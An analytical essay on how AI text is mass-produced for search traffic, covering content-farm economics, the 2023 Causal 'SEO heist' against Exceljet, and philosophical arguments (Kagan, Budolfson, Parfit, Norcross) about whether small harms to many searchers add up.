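# Mass AI Content Generation and the Quality of Search Results and Shared Online Information

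## How AI text is mass-produced for search traffic

Mass-produced web content is text published in bulk mainly to win visits or sales. The practice is older than AI. Content farms, which publish large amounts of cheap text and depend on search engines for visitors, long relied on low-paid human writers. The cost fell sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, can write an article in seconds for a few cents or less. Google uses the term "scaled content abuse" in its spam policy. *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) defines this as producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or machines write them.

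### How a page earns money

When someone enters a query, such as "how to remove duplicates in Excel", a search engine compares it with stored copies of web pages and returns a ranked list. The ranking depends on signals that include how well the text matches the query and which other sites link to the page. People mostly click near the top, so a high ranking is worth money. If a new page takes third place, the page that held it drops to fourth and loses some of its visitors, which is called displacement. Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the work of getting pages ranked highly. Business Insider's *Inside the first 'SEO heist' of the AI era* (2023) explains that basic SEO means finding out what people search for and supplying pages to match, though some practitioners also use more dubious tricks.

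A page can earn money from visitors by showing advertisements, selling the publisher's own product, or carrying affiliate links, which pay the publisher a commission when a reader buys from another shop. Some pages can earn money without readers. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a survey of sites whose prose is mostly machine-written ("AI-dominant" sites), found 32 identical-looking sites that carried no ads. They linked instead to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to raise their own search rankings.

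Publishers usually measure advertising income per thousand page views. Google's *Revenue per thousand impressions (RPM)* defines RPM as estimated earnings divided by page views, times 1,000. A page that earns $0.15 from 25 views has an RPM of $6.

Estimates of the going rate vary widely. Scenarical's *Website Ad Revenue Calculator*, an undated page, gives $2 to $5 for AdSense, Google's advertising service for websites, $4 to $12 for its rival Ezoic, and $15 to $30 or more for Mediavine, which rejects small sites. Thrad's *AI App Monetization* puts AdSense-style ads on phones at $0.25 to $5 in 2026, while WeForAds' *ad revenue benchmarks 2026* estimates $6 to $30 for a site with 500,000 monthly views. These are trade figures, some from companies that sell advertising services, and are reliable only to an order of magnitude. AI-dominant sites probably earn rates towards the bottom of these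 ranges. He and Govindan found that 16.9% of them used AdSense, compared with 12.1% of other sites, while 3.7% used the better-paying networks, compared with 6.3% of other sites. Requests for subscriptions or donations were also less common on AI-dominant sites (3.1% against 8.6%), which is consistent with a business that depends on one-off visits.

Publishers are less certain to get clicks from search now that Google shows AI Overviews, which are generated summaries that draw on publishers' pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) points out that the summary replaces a visit that would have earned the publisher money.

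### The economics of a content farm

An operator starts with keywords, the phrases that people type into a search box, and usually generates them by filling in the blanks in a template. Lily Ray, a search consultant who tracked more than 220 sites that use AI writing tools, lists eight such templates in *It Works Until It Doesn't* (2026), including "What is X", "Best X for Y" and "X vs Y". With fifty products, "X vs Y" alone yields 1,225 possible comparisons.

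A new site has few links pointing to it and tends to rank poorly, so some operators buy an old one. Nebojša Vujinović, the subject of WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business*, described buying up to ten established websites a day. His example was a closed restaurant whose site still has links from the BBC or Forbes. Press Gazette's *Google promises Discover fix as more fake AI stories top rankings* reports that some publishers of AI-written news do the same. HackySackGame.com, once an empty placeholder, has published advice on injuries.

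The next step, writing the text, is the cheap part. To test their detector on machine-written sites, He and Govindan had eight language models write new text for 1,172 sites, at about 15 pages each. Their budget was $300, or under two cents a page, even though each page took two requests to a model, one to describe the original and one to write the replacement. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a 2026 study by a marketing firm, puts the cost of paying people instead at hundreds of dollars, though content farms surely paid their writers less than a marketing firm would.

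Publishing also takes little labour. In June 2024 a reporter at 404 Media paid $365.63 for an automated news site, which published 53 articles in one day. Commercial AI website builders cost $20 to $120 a site, which was more than He and Govindan's team could afford but is a small expense for a business.

Suppose an article costs two cents and the site earns $2 per thousand views. Ten views pay for the article, whereas one that cost $200 would need 100,000. Hosting, domain names and the operator's time are extra costs, but they rise slowly with the number of pages. The operator therefore doesn't need to guess which subjects will do well. A thousand articles cost $20, and a single article with 10,000 views covers the cost of the text for the whole batch, even if nobody reads the other 999.

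Site owners often remove pages that fail or stop attracting traffic. By May 2026, 54% of the sites Ray tracked had lost at least 30% of their peak search traffic, and 22% had lost at least 75%. Typically, the number of pages grew for six to twelve months, traffic peaked soon afterwards, and most of the gain disappeared within the following year. Many owners then deleted or redirected the pages. Ray's figures are estimates without a comparison group, and she claims only a correlation. Almost any site also looks worse when compared with its own best month. If the pattern is right, mass-producing pages is a poor choice for a company with a reputation to protect, but still worthwhile for an operator who needed only ten views a page.

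### The main forms

The simplest form is a batch of articles on an ordinary business's blog, meant to bring in possible customers from search. Networks of sites are closer to the old content farm. The largest group that He and Govindan traced to one advertising account had 18 sites and over 290,000 posts. In France, the journalist Jean-Marc Manach has been counting AI-written news sites since 2024. Waugh (2025) reported in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* that many of their owners hope to earn thousands of dollars a day from ads by getting articles into Google Discover, a feed that recommends articles to phone users who have not searched for anything. By July 2026, Manach had counted more than 15,000 sites in French. Fewer than 300 operators ran most of them, according to Jordaan (2026) in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*.

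Other operators buy publications that already have a reputation. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that Brown Brothers Media acquired established publications on subjects such as space travel and parenting and filled them with many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. In 2025, the company had boasted of 50 million monthly page views across its network. It stopped publishing after the investigation, at least for the time being, according to *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), which appeared two weeks later.

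Ebooks are mass-produced in the same way to appear in a shop's own search results, but they earn money per sale instead of per view. AI has increased the number of new releases there too. Profit margins are thin across this kind of work. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, read thousands of discussions on underground forums and found that AI was being adopted mainly in "large-scale, low-profit passive income schemes" that existed before it. AI text is also posted on shared platforms, though there are fewer ways to earn from it where the platform controls the payments. Medium, Pixiv and Reddit all forbid users to earn money from AI-generated content, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

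The newest form is pages written for chatbots. Ray describes "FAQ farms", where each page has one question, answered in the first paragraph so that AI assistants will copy and cite it. The industry term for this is generative engine optimisation (GEO). Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, link it to a surge in low-quality AI sites. They cite the advertising measurement firm DoubleVerify, which counted more than five times as many such sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Monthly ad requests from these pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September. One page can make several requests, so these are not counts of readers.

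For years, sites have used cheap writers with no knowledge of the subject, each borrowing from the last. Search Engine Land's *The great SEO heist* argues that AI merely took the writers out. That is a fair description of the text, but removing the writers also changed how much of it a site can publish. Each extra page on the old content farms had to earn back a writer's fee, which limited the number of pages, and AI has almost removed that limit.

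Some publishers use AI to help human writers rather than replace them, which makes AI text harder to count. AI-generated text is written mostly by a model, from a title or a short instruction. AI-assisted text starts with a person, who then has a model edit or extend it. Studies classify assisted text differently. He and Govindan class a site as human if people wrote the pages and a model only polished them. Graphite, when it uses the detector Pangram, adds the AI-assisted share of an article to the AI share and calls the article "primarily AI" if the total exceeds the human share, so it could count the same polished article as AI. *SlopShape* (2026), a study of commercial blogs, found that unedited AI posts could be detected almost perfectly by their wording, but reworded ones could not be detected reliably.

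### The 2023 "SEO heist"

On 24 November 2023 Jake Ward, a marketer who posts on X as jakezward (2023), announced that he and his colleagues had pulled off "an SEO heist using AI". They had taken a competitor's sitemap, the file that lists a website's pages for search engines, turned the addresses into article titles, and had AI write 1,800 articles. The software could turn an address ending in "how-to-make-soup" into the title "A Beginner's Guide to Making Soup" and an outline. Publishing took a few hours. Eighteen months later, Ward claimed 3.6 million total visits, 490,000 a month, and first-page rankings for 13,000 search phrases. The thread also advertised the writing tool, inviting readers at the end to try it.

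Ward's client was Causal, a start-up that sold business-planning software. The competitor was Exceljet, a site of Excel tutorials. David Bruns had run it since 2012 and made his living from it. He told Business Insider that Exceljet had about two million users a month in 2022 and just over one million in 2023. Bruns found errors in some of Causal's articles, including a description of an Excel feature that does not exist. Google had displayed that description at the top of its results.

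It is less clear how much of Bruns's loss Ward caused. Business Insider, using estimates from the analytics firm Ahrefs, reports that Causal's search traffic rose from under 10,000 visits a week in May 2022 to over 600,000 a week in October 2023. The weekly unit looks wrong, because Ward claimed only 490,000 visits a month, and *The 25 Biggest Traffic Losers in SaaS in 2024* (Law, 2024) gives Ahrefs' estimate for August 2023 as 307,158 a month. If the monthly figures are right, Exceljet lost far more visitors than Causal gained, so the copying cannot explain the whole fall. Business Insider also mentions changes to Google's ranking, Bruns's rebuild of the site, and ordinary competitors as possible causes.

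Causal's estimated traffic then fell by more than two thirds between early October and mid-December 2023, dropping sharply shortly after Ward's thread. Law attributes the collapse to a manual penalty, meaning that staff at Google demoted the site by hand. By August 2024 the estimate was 1,485 visits a month, down 99.5% in a year, and the addresses of the offending articles led only to the front page of Causal's blog. The company itself survived and was later bought. Its co-founder announced in a post titled *Tell HN* that it was joining the software group Lucanet.

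It is unknown how much Causal earned from the articles, since it sold planning software and most people who want help with an Excel formula are not looking to buy that. If it had shown AdSense ads instead, 3.6 million visits at $2 to $5 per thousand would have earned $7,200 to $18,000.

Ward argued that he had done what every content marketer does, only faster, and found it odd that something acceptable when done once should become unethical at scale.

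### Who bears the cost

Neither Bruns nor the people looking for help with Excel had any say in Ward's plan. Economists call a cost external when it falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it, as factory smoke falls on the neighbours. A searcher may get a wrong answer or lose time. Manach told Waugh about a man looking for information on software who had to open eight links before reaching a site that was not on Manach's list of AI-written sites. If a machine-written page answers the question well, the searcher loses nothing and may benefit.

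Some of the harm may fall on the information commons rather than on any particular searcher. The commons is the openly shared stock of web pages, reference works and forums that many people use and no one owns as a whole. Search engines and AI assistants also draw on it. If Google puts an invented Excel feature at the top of its results, the error can spread to tutorials and chatbots' answers long after the original page is gone.

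Bruns is an unusual victim because he can be identified and can show his losses. Typically, one identifiable publisher gains, while a very large number of people each lose a few seconds, or a little trust in what they read, and never learn who was responsible for the page. If each of Ward's 3.6 million visits had wasted ten seconds, a figure chosen only to illustrate scale, the total would be 10,000 hours, though no single visitor would have had much to complain about. People disagree about whether the harm such a publisher does is negligible or serious, and how to weigh it against what the publisher earns.

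## The view that one more page costs searchers almost nothing

The most permissive view of mass-produced content is that one more page does searchers almost no harm, and that a publisher who adds a thousand does little more harm than that. Supporters of this view rely mainly on search data and on an argument about information overload that is older than AI text.

### The case for the view

Most web pages get no readers from search. In *96.55% of Content Gets No Traffic From Google* (2023), Soulo, head of marketing at Ahrefs, examined about 14 billion pages in the company's database and estimated that 96.55% got no visits from Google and another 1.94% got between one and ten a month. Ahrefs' *107 SEO Statistics for 2026* gives the same 96.55% figure, which is surely the old measurement reprinted. Chris (2026), in *SEO Statistics 2026*, puts the share of indexable pages with fewer than ten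 clicks a month at 94.2%. That is a marketing agency's own figure and deserves less trust, but it is consistent with Soulo's estimate. According to Ahrefs' *How long does it take to rank*, only 1.74% of new pages reach the top ten results within a year, down from 5.7% in 2017.

"No traffic" here means no traffic that Ahrefs can detect. The firm estimates visits from a list of known queries that omits rare ones. Soulo describes searching for a way to pull a sitemap into a Google spreadsheet and solving the problem within seconds of clicking the top result, a page whose search traffic Ahrefs estimated at zero. Still, the error would have to be enormous to change the overall finding.

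Search engines also leave out or rank low much of what they find. Law (2026), in *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content*, sampled one page from each of a million domains and could test about 100,000 of them for AI text. Google had indexed 49% of the pages with little AI text and 40% of those that were at least four-fifths AI. In a separate sample, pages with less AI text appeared in results two to three times as often. Law attributes these differences to the poor quality that tends to go with heavy use of AI, not to any Google rule against it. The gap in indexing is small, so most of the filtering evidently happens later, in the ranking.

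The writer Clay Shirky made the general form of this argument in a 2008 talk, described in *Clay Shirky on the Need for Better Information Filters*. He argued that what people call information overload is really "filter failure". There is always more to read than anyone can read, so the total matters much less than what reaches each person. Edge's *Information Overload* takes up the idea and adds that digital filters don't remove what they leave out, so it stays available to anyone else who wants it. If that is right, a bad page is no problem at position 400 in Google's results, and if it reaches the top, the fault is in Google's ranking. *Situational overload and ambient overload*, an essay that doubts Shirky's idea, admits that it is reassuring, because people can build better filters.

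Readers can use the back button to leave a useless page within seconds. This works well when the page is obviously thin, but badly when it looks fine and is wrong. Someone who reads about an Excel feature that doesn't exist will probably search the menus for it before leaving the page.

Cheap writing also does some good. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) raise several concerns about AI text, but they note that it can help non-native speakers and people with limited literacy join online discussions, and can bring knowledge into languages with little written material. They also found no significant fall in factual accuracy as AI text spread. A two-person firm that could never afford hundreds of dollars for an article can now explain its own product. Some topics interest too few people for any publisher to pay a writer to cover them, and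 Soulo's spreadsheet problem suggests how welcome a page on such a topic can be. These benefits are good reasons to let people write with AI, but weaker reasons to publish 1,800 articles on subjects that a competitor's site already covers.

The argument that Google is to blame is weaker still. Google chooses the order of its results, but publishers study that order to make their pages rank higher, and the filter sometimes fails because they succeed. Searchers lose the same amount of time whoever is at fault, and we still need to work out how large that loss is.

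### Ten places

Suppose searchers look only at the first ten results for a query, and each position gets a fixed number of visits. A new page that ranks eleventh or lower then changes nothing for anyone, and one that enters the top ten must push another page out.

Suppose the eighth, ninth and tenth places get 20, 15 and 12 visits a month, and a new page takes eighth. The page that was eighth falls to ninth and loses 5 visits, the old ninth falls to tenth and loses 3, and the old tenth drops out and loses all 12. These losses total 20, the number of visits the new page gains. Wherever the new page enters, the other pages together lose as many visits as it gains.

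Searchers lose something only if the new page is worse for them than the pages they would have opened instead. Write *d* for that difference, averaged over visits. It could stand for wasted seconds or for the cost of a wrong answer, and it is negative if the new page is better. If *p* is the chance that the page gets in, and *v* is the number of visits it then receives, then:

expected harm = *p* × *v* × *d*

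With Ahrefs' 1.74% as the chance, 20 visits a month, and the same illustrative loss of ten seconds a visit as before, the expected harm is about 3.5 seconds a month. That total is shared among everyone who types that query, so it is hard to object to.

Of a thousand such pages on a thousand different queries, about 983 never rank well enough to draw visits, so they waste none of searchers' time. The other 17 together get around 350 visits a month and waste nearly an hour. Marginal harm is the harm one more page adds, which is zero for almost every page in the batch. Average harm is the total divided by the number of pages, or three and a half seconds a month. Someone who says "my page made no difference" will usually be right. Whether that is a good reason to publish depends on which of the two measures a publisher should use before knowing how the pages will do.

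### Kagan's chickens

Philosophers have argued about this mostly in connection with meat. Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends on its results, but buying one chicken seems to have none, because the butcher does not contact the farm after every sale. Yet if everybody stopped buying chicken, farms would raise far fewer birds.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, answers with the example of a butcher who buys chickens in crates of 25 and orders another crate whenever 25 have been sold. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know how many have been sold therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 birds to suffer, so the expected harm is one bird's suffering. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a larger crate lowers the chance and raises the harm in the same proportion. In general, if *n*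 acts together do harm *B*, and each is equally likely to be the trigger, each has an expected harm of *B*/*n*, which is also the average harm.

Kagan then corrects the story in a way that matters for search. A purchase makes a difference only if the total number of chickens bought that day is an exact multiple of 25. If 25 people buy one, each of them makes a difference, because the order would not have gone out if any of them had stayed home. If 67 people buy one, none of them does, because 66 purchases would have led to the same two crates. A shopper who doesn't know the total still has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference, so the answer is the same as before.

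For a batch of pages on unrelated queries, the simpler version is enough. Kagan notes in a footnote that group size doesn't affect the calculation when each person has a fixed chance of triggering the harm, whatever the others do. Similarly, a page about soup doesn't affect the chances of a page about spreadsheets. The publisher can't tell beforehand which 17 pages will get in, so each has the same small chance, and its expected harm equals the average for the batch. On Kagan's reasoning, "this page will probably never be seen" is no better an excuse than "this chicken will probably not trigger an order".

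### Budolfson's buffers

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks it is too quick to infer the effect of a single act from the average effect. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour burns the rest for heat. Richard would print 25,000 next month if he sold more than 18,000 this month. One more sale would cause that increase only if it were the 18,001st and last of the month, and a customer who knows these figures knows that this will almost certainly not happen. Richard prints more than one shirt per sale on average, but the expected effect of one more sale on the number he prints is practically nothing.

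Budolfson calls the slack between ordinary sales and the trigger a buffer, and finds buffers throughout the meat supply chain, for example when a shop sells its out-of-date meat to a dog food plant. Even a small buffer, if people can rely on it, makes it very unlikely that one purchase will reach the trigger. Dividing the total harm by the number of people correctly estimates the harm to expect from one person only for someone who knows nothing except the average, and people generally know more.

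Search results also have buffers. If a new site with no links to it publishes a page on removing duplicates in Excel, dozens of established tutorials will rank above it. The page's chance of reaching the top ten may be far below 1.74%, and the publisher can know this in advance. For such a page, Budolfson is right that the expected harm is close to zero.

Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that thresholds still exist when there are buffers but are further apart, which makes a trigger less likely and its effect larger. Budolfson had anticipated this and doubts that the effect grows enough to compensate, since ranchers, for example, barely respond to a one-cent change in price. Hedden answers that lower profits affect investment over the years. Hedden's more useful point is that the T-shirt customer can ignore the trigger only because the example specifies exactly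 where it is and how sales have gone. Real shoppers know neither, and Hedden doubts that even industry experts could say where the thresholds for chicken are.

Publishers know much more than shoppers do, and they use that knowledge to get closer to the threshold. Soulo advises them to look for subjects with many searches, a low difficulty score, and at least one site in the top five that is no stronger than their own. In Budolfson's terms, this is a method for finding thin buffers. The 1.74% is an average over all kinds of new pages, so it probably understates the chances of a publisher who follows the method with any skill. By Jake Ward's own count, the articles written for Causal averaged about 110 visits a month each, whereas only about 1.5% of the pages in Soulo's data got more than ten. Figures for the typical web page are therefore a poor guide to a batch like Ward's.

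*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) suggests another way to think about buffers, by asking how many people would have to act together to overcome one. If the number is so large that even a sizeable group would achieve nothing, the group has no more reason to act than an individual does. Someone shopping for meat has no control over what other shoppers buy, whereas a publisher with thousands of pages controls all of them.

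### Why traffic and displacement come together

A bigger difference between the shopper and the publisher is that the shopper can benefit without causing harm. The shopper takes the chicken home whether or not the purchase triggers an order, so the benefit is certain while the harm is unlikely. That is why Budolfson's argument depends so much on how unlikely the harm is. A publisher who lives on advertising earns money from a page only if people visit it. In the ten-place model, a page gets visits only by taking them from other pages, so the visits that bring the publisher income also cause the harm.

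If a page earns *r* per visit, its expected income is *p* × *v* × *r*, and its expected harm is *p* × *v* × *d*. Dividing harm by income cancels the chance of getting in (*p*) and the number of visits (*v*), leaving *d*/*r*. The ratio is therefore the same however unlikely the page is to be seen. Stronger buffers don't change it, because they reduce harm and income by the same proportion.

At $2 per thousand views, towards the low end of the trade estimates, *r* is a fifth of a cent. If an hour of a searcher's time is worth $10, that is the value of about seven-tenths of a second. So if a page wastes even one second per visit compared with the pages it displaced, the lost time is worth more than the page earns. This assumes that seconds lost by different people can be added together, which some philosophers deny. The comparison also overstates the page's benefit, because some of its income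 is a loss to other publishers. If the displaced pages carried similar ads, their owners lose about as much as the new page's publisher gains.

Production costs also set a minimum number of visits for a publisher to break even. If a two-cent article needs ten views to recover its cost, a batch of a thousand needs 10,000 visits to pay for the text. If each visit wastes ten seconds, visitors have lost about 28 hours by that point. A publisher whose business isn't failing therefore can't truthfully claim that nobody sees the pages, and has to defend them some other way, such as by arguing that they are good.

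Harm to searchers is less closely tied to income for publishers who don't depend on search visits for their money. Sites built to sell links, for instance, may well earn money without a single reader. A company whose articles bring in customers for its software may also earn far more per visit than an advertising site does, which lowers the ratio of harm to income but not the harm itself.

### When the next page is just as bad

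A publisher with traffic can also argue that its page does no harm if searchers would otherwise have read something equally poor, as they might have. Suppose twelve content farms have published nearly identical articles on the same query, and ten of those articles fill the results. If one of the ten farms deletes its article, the eleventh article moves up and searchers notice no difference. Each farm in the top ten gets visits but does no marginal harm, although together they have ruined the page of results. Likewise, none of the shoppers in Kagan's group of 67 made a difference.

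Kagan accepts that if a reliable caller told the shopper that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, the purchase would do no harm, and a consequentialist would have no complaint about its effect on chickens. Shoppers don't get such calls, but publishers can get similar information by typing the query into Google and reading the ten results.

That information goes out of date, however. Google may demote half of those sites next month, and then an article that had only taken another farm's place would be keeping out a good one. The defence also doesn't cover the farms that arrived first. A farm that displaced a good tutorial in January harmed searchers every day until there were enough imitators that another would have taken its place. The defence works best where the results are already bad, and even there it shows only that the latest page didn't make them worse.

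Nefsky (2016) argues in *The Problem of Collective Impact* that an act can help bring about an outcome even if it makes no difference to it, which most people assume is impossible. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) discusses at length an example from Derek Parfit, in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man about a drop, too little for him to feel. Nefsky thinks that adding a pint still helps as long as the men might go thirsty because too few people gave one, and might get relief because enough people did. It is superfluous only if the outcome is already settled or the water could play no part in settling it. Voters seem to think this way when they turn out for a candidate without expecting one ballot to decide the election.

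Nefsky doubts that an appeal to solidarity or to joining in could by itself explain why someone should give the water. Someone who only wanted to express concern for the thirsty men could hold up a banner and keep the water. Similarly, a publisher could sign a pledge for a better web and keep publishing.

On this account, a publisher has some reason to hold back even if another content farm's article would take the place, as long as it is still open whether such articles will fill the search results. The strength of that reason is less clear. It weakens as the contribution gets smaller and as the outcome gets closer to being settled, so there may be hardly any reason left for a query that content farms already dominate. Nefsky also argues that the duty in these cases is "imperfect", a term from Kant, meaning that people must refrain enough of the time and no single act shows whether they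 have. A content farm fails this duty because it never refrains, while a blogger who occasionally publishes a thin page has probably met it.

### Where the model stops

A page that people see may be an improvement, in which case *d* is negative and the same arithmetic gives an expected benefit that grows with traffic. We can determine the sign of *d* only from evidence about the quality of the pages, not from the model.

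The model also measures harm per visit, and visits are becoming a poorer measure of what people read. According to Ahrefs' *New Research* (2026), Google's AI Overviews are now associated with a 58% lower click rate for the top-ranking page, up from 34.5% eight months earlier. If a summary repeats an error from a page, it can mislead people who never open the page. The publisher earns nothing from those people, so the harm is greater than the income.

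An extra page can burden search engines and moderators even if no searcher reads it. A search engine has to fetch a page before it can decide to ignore it. One publisher's pages add little to this work. Soulo reports that Ahrefs' main crawler gets through ten million pages every two minutes, so a thousand more would hardly register. Search companies can also limit how much they fetch. Law quotes the consultant Dan Taylor, who says that Google may fetch a new site's pages in a burst and then cut back if the site lacks the standing to support so many. Moderators on a shared platform are in a worse position, because they may have to look at a post to remove it, even when they catch it before any user sees it.

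Unread pages can also end up in the training data for language models. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written or AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites, so a model that learns from recent web pages will learn from a narrower range of text. They expect the effect mainly in the first stage of training, which relies on web text, and they leave open whether quality declines when the text comes from many different models and not just from a model's own predecessors. One publisher's share of any such decline must be minute, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone visited the pages.

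## The view that small costs to many searchers add up

Comparing the seconds a page wastes with the dollars it earns makes sense only if we can add up the seconds different people lose. Supporters of full aggregation think we can. They hold that a harm counts just as much when it is spread across a million people as when one person bears all of it, so enough small harms outweigh any benefit.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives an example similar to search. Most people in a suburb drive to the city, and the buses sit in the same traffic. Someone who drives instead of taking the bus saves some time but may delay a thousand other people by two seconds each. Those delays total more than half an hour, though each seems too small to matter morally. If most people drive because they think two seconds doesn't matter, everyone loses a lot of time every day.

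### Five mistakes in moral mathematics

The commuters appear near the end of a chapter on five mistakes that Parfit thinks people make about acts that affect many others.

One mistake is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group does. The right comparison is between what happens if a person acts and what happens if they don't. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. A fifth person can join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people. Counted in equal shares, joining saves twenty miners, so it seems better. But the other four would have saved all the miners anyway, so joining saves no one extra and the ten other people die. The ten-place model applies the same comparison to web pages.

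Looking only at the effects of single acts is also a mistake. If two people shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal, neither shooter changed the outcome. Both still acted wrongly, because together they killed someone. The dozen content farms that publish near-identical articles are in a similar position.

A third mistake is to ignore tiny chances. If each reactor component has a one-in-a-million chance of failing disastrously on any given day, and there are many reactors with many such components, a catastrophe will come fairly soon. Similarly, a publisher with thousands of pages, each unlikely to be seen, is taking a small chance many times.

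The last two mistakes are to ignore effects on many people because they are very small, or because nobody can perceive them. The first of these is more relevant to search, because searchers can perceive ten wasted seconds. A slight loss of variety in what people read might be an imperceptible effect. Parfit uses the same arguments against both mistakes, and his best-known example is about imperceptible effects.

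### The harmless torturers

In what Parfit calls the bad old days, a thousand torturers each have one victim and one machine. Each turn of a machine's switch increases the pain by too little for the victim to notice, but after a thousand turns the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every switch still turns a thousand times, so the victims suffer exactly as before. But now no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse, so each can claim to harm nobody. Parfit thinks they are acting just as wrongly as before, and his view is hard to dispute.

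Why each torturer acts wrongly is harder to explain. In a talk near the end of his life, Parfit described two explanations. On the "single-act" view, each torturer does wrong by adding a little pain to each of a thousand people, which adds up to as much suffering as one torturer used to inflict on one victim. On the "many-acts" view, each does wrong by taking part in a set of acts that together cause great suffering.

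The single-act view works only if pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, which sounds like a contradiction. Parfit defends the idea with his example of the water cart for thirsty men. Suppose there are a thousand men and the cart already holds a hundred pints. Another pint would give each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. If a change that nobody notices can't relieve thirst, that pint does no good, and neither does any later one, up to the thousandth. A full pint each would then relieve the men's thirst no more than a tenth of a pint would, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that some of the additions must help without anyone noticing. In the talk, he compared this to the hour hand of a clock, which moves too slowly for anyone to see.

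To separate the two views, Parfit imagines that only one torturer turns up for work, on a day when the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. The torturer presses the button once. On the single-act view this is as wrong as before, but on the many-acts view there is no group of torturers for the act to belong to. Parfit was inclined to think it wrong but knew many people who disagreed, so in 1984 he relied on what groups do together. Parfit (1988) took this back in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, where he thought that we never need to appeal to combined effects and that people should judge each act by its own possible effects, weighted by their probability. In the late talk he defended the many-acts view again because people find it less counterintuitive, though he still thought it important that a single act's effects can count.

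This disagreement doesn't help publishers much. The many-acts view applies to content farms because there are many of them, and a single farm with hundreds of thousands of visitors may waste hundreds of hours of their time.

The talk also has a more direct argument for adding up small amounts. Suppose you can give one person an extra year of life or each of a million people an extra minute. Most of us would choose the year. Suppose a million people each face this choice, and the same million people stand to benefit. If all the givers choose the year, each recipient can get one year, but if they all choose the minutes, each recipient gets a million minutes, or nearly two years. So a preference for large, concentrated benefits can leave everyone worse off.

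The argument fits search fairly well, because the same people repeatedly come across bad pages. Someone who loses ten seconds a day loses about an hour a year. The argument is weaker for a harm that each person suffers only once, because the lost seconds don't add up for any one person.

Parfit had cases like air pollution in mind. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agreed that we shouldn't ignore slight harms to large numbers of people, and cited the disasters at Chernobyl and Bhopal, where many people allegedly suffered slight harm they could not perceive.

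### Headaches and lives

If small harms add up without limit, enough of them must outweigh even a death. Norcross (1997) accepts this in *Comparing Harms*. He argues that, for a consequentialist, it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to stop a large enough number of mild headaches.

He reaches this conclusion in small steps. Enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, and enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle. The harms get gradually more serious until they reach mutilation, and enough mutilations are worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive, meaning that A is worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then enough headaches are worse than a death.

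Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to reject transitivity or find a step that fails. The most promising step to reject is the one from death to lesser harms, but rejecting it implies that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Norcross doubts that anyone who thinks about it seriously believes that. He spends much of the paper defending transitivity against cases in which a long series of small changes seems to lead to an absurd conclusion. One case compares two years of torture with millions of years of a sore hangnail. He replies that nobody can imagine millions of years of anything, so our sense that the torture must be worse isn't reliable.

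Norcross also argues that most people already accept something similar. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many American lives each year, and the main thing lost would be convenience. Yet most people don't think the country is obliged to adopt it. He considers eight possible differences between not adopting the limit and killing someone to stop headaches, and rejects them all. For example, drivers choose to take the risk, but children in the back seat don't, and neither do people who die from the extra exhaust fumes. Killing someone may be worse than letting them die, but that undermines the comparison only if one killing is worse than letting any number of people die. Otherwise a larger number of headaches would make up the difference.

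*Headaches*, a short post by an economist at Marginal Revolution (2006), accepts the conclusion outright. It points out that some coal miners will die horribly so that other people can have heat and electricity, and that few of us think we must therefore give up electricity.

In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) uses risk to reach the same conclusion. One death is better than exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of dying, because that risk would kill five of them on average. A one-in-a-million risk of dying is in turn better than a moderate headache that lasts all day, at least judging by the risks people take for convenience. So one death is better than five million such headaches.

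These arguments make it hard to say where adding should stop, but their conclusion is still hard to accept. According to a comment on the transcript of Parfit's talk, Anders Sandberg asked from the audience about the moral relevance of Apple laptops starting up half a second slower. If 100 million people start one every day, together they wait about 580 extra years per year, or seven lifetimes of 80 years. Waiting for a laptop is much better than being dead, but even if it is only a hundredth as bad as losing the time altogether, the delay would match the loss of a lifetime every fourteen years. A full aggregator has to accept that or explain why half a second doesn't count at all.

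A publisher's advertising income matters more than ten seconds of one person's time, but far less than a life. Weighing that income against the time many searchers lose is therefore closer to comparing a sprained ankle with many headaches, the step in Norcross's argument that hardly anyone disputes.

### A cost the publisher doesn't pay

Economists can make a separate argument against mass-produced pages. A publisher considers only its own income and costs. Suppose a page costs two cents to make, earns five cents, and wastes searchers' time worth twenty cents. The publisher makes three cents by publishing it, although everyone together is seventeen cents worse off. If the publisher also had to pay the twenty cents, the page would not be worth publishing. Because it doesn't, it keeps adding pages until the next one would no longer earn back its two cents, and by then many of them have done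 more harm than good. In general, producers who don't bear an external cost produce too much.

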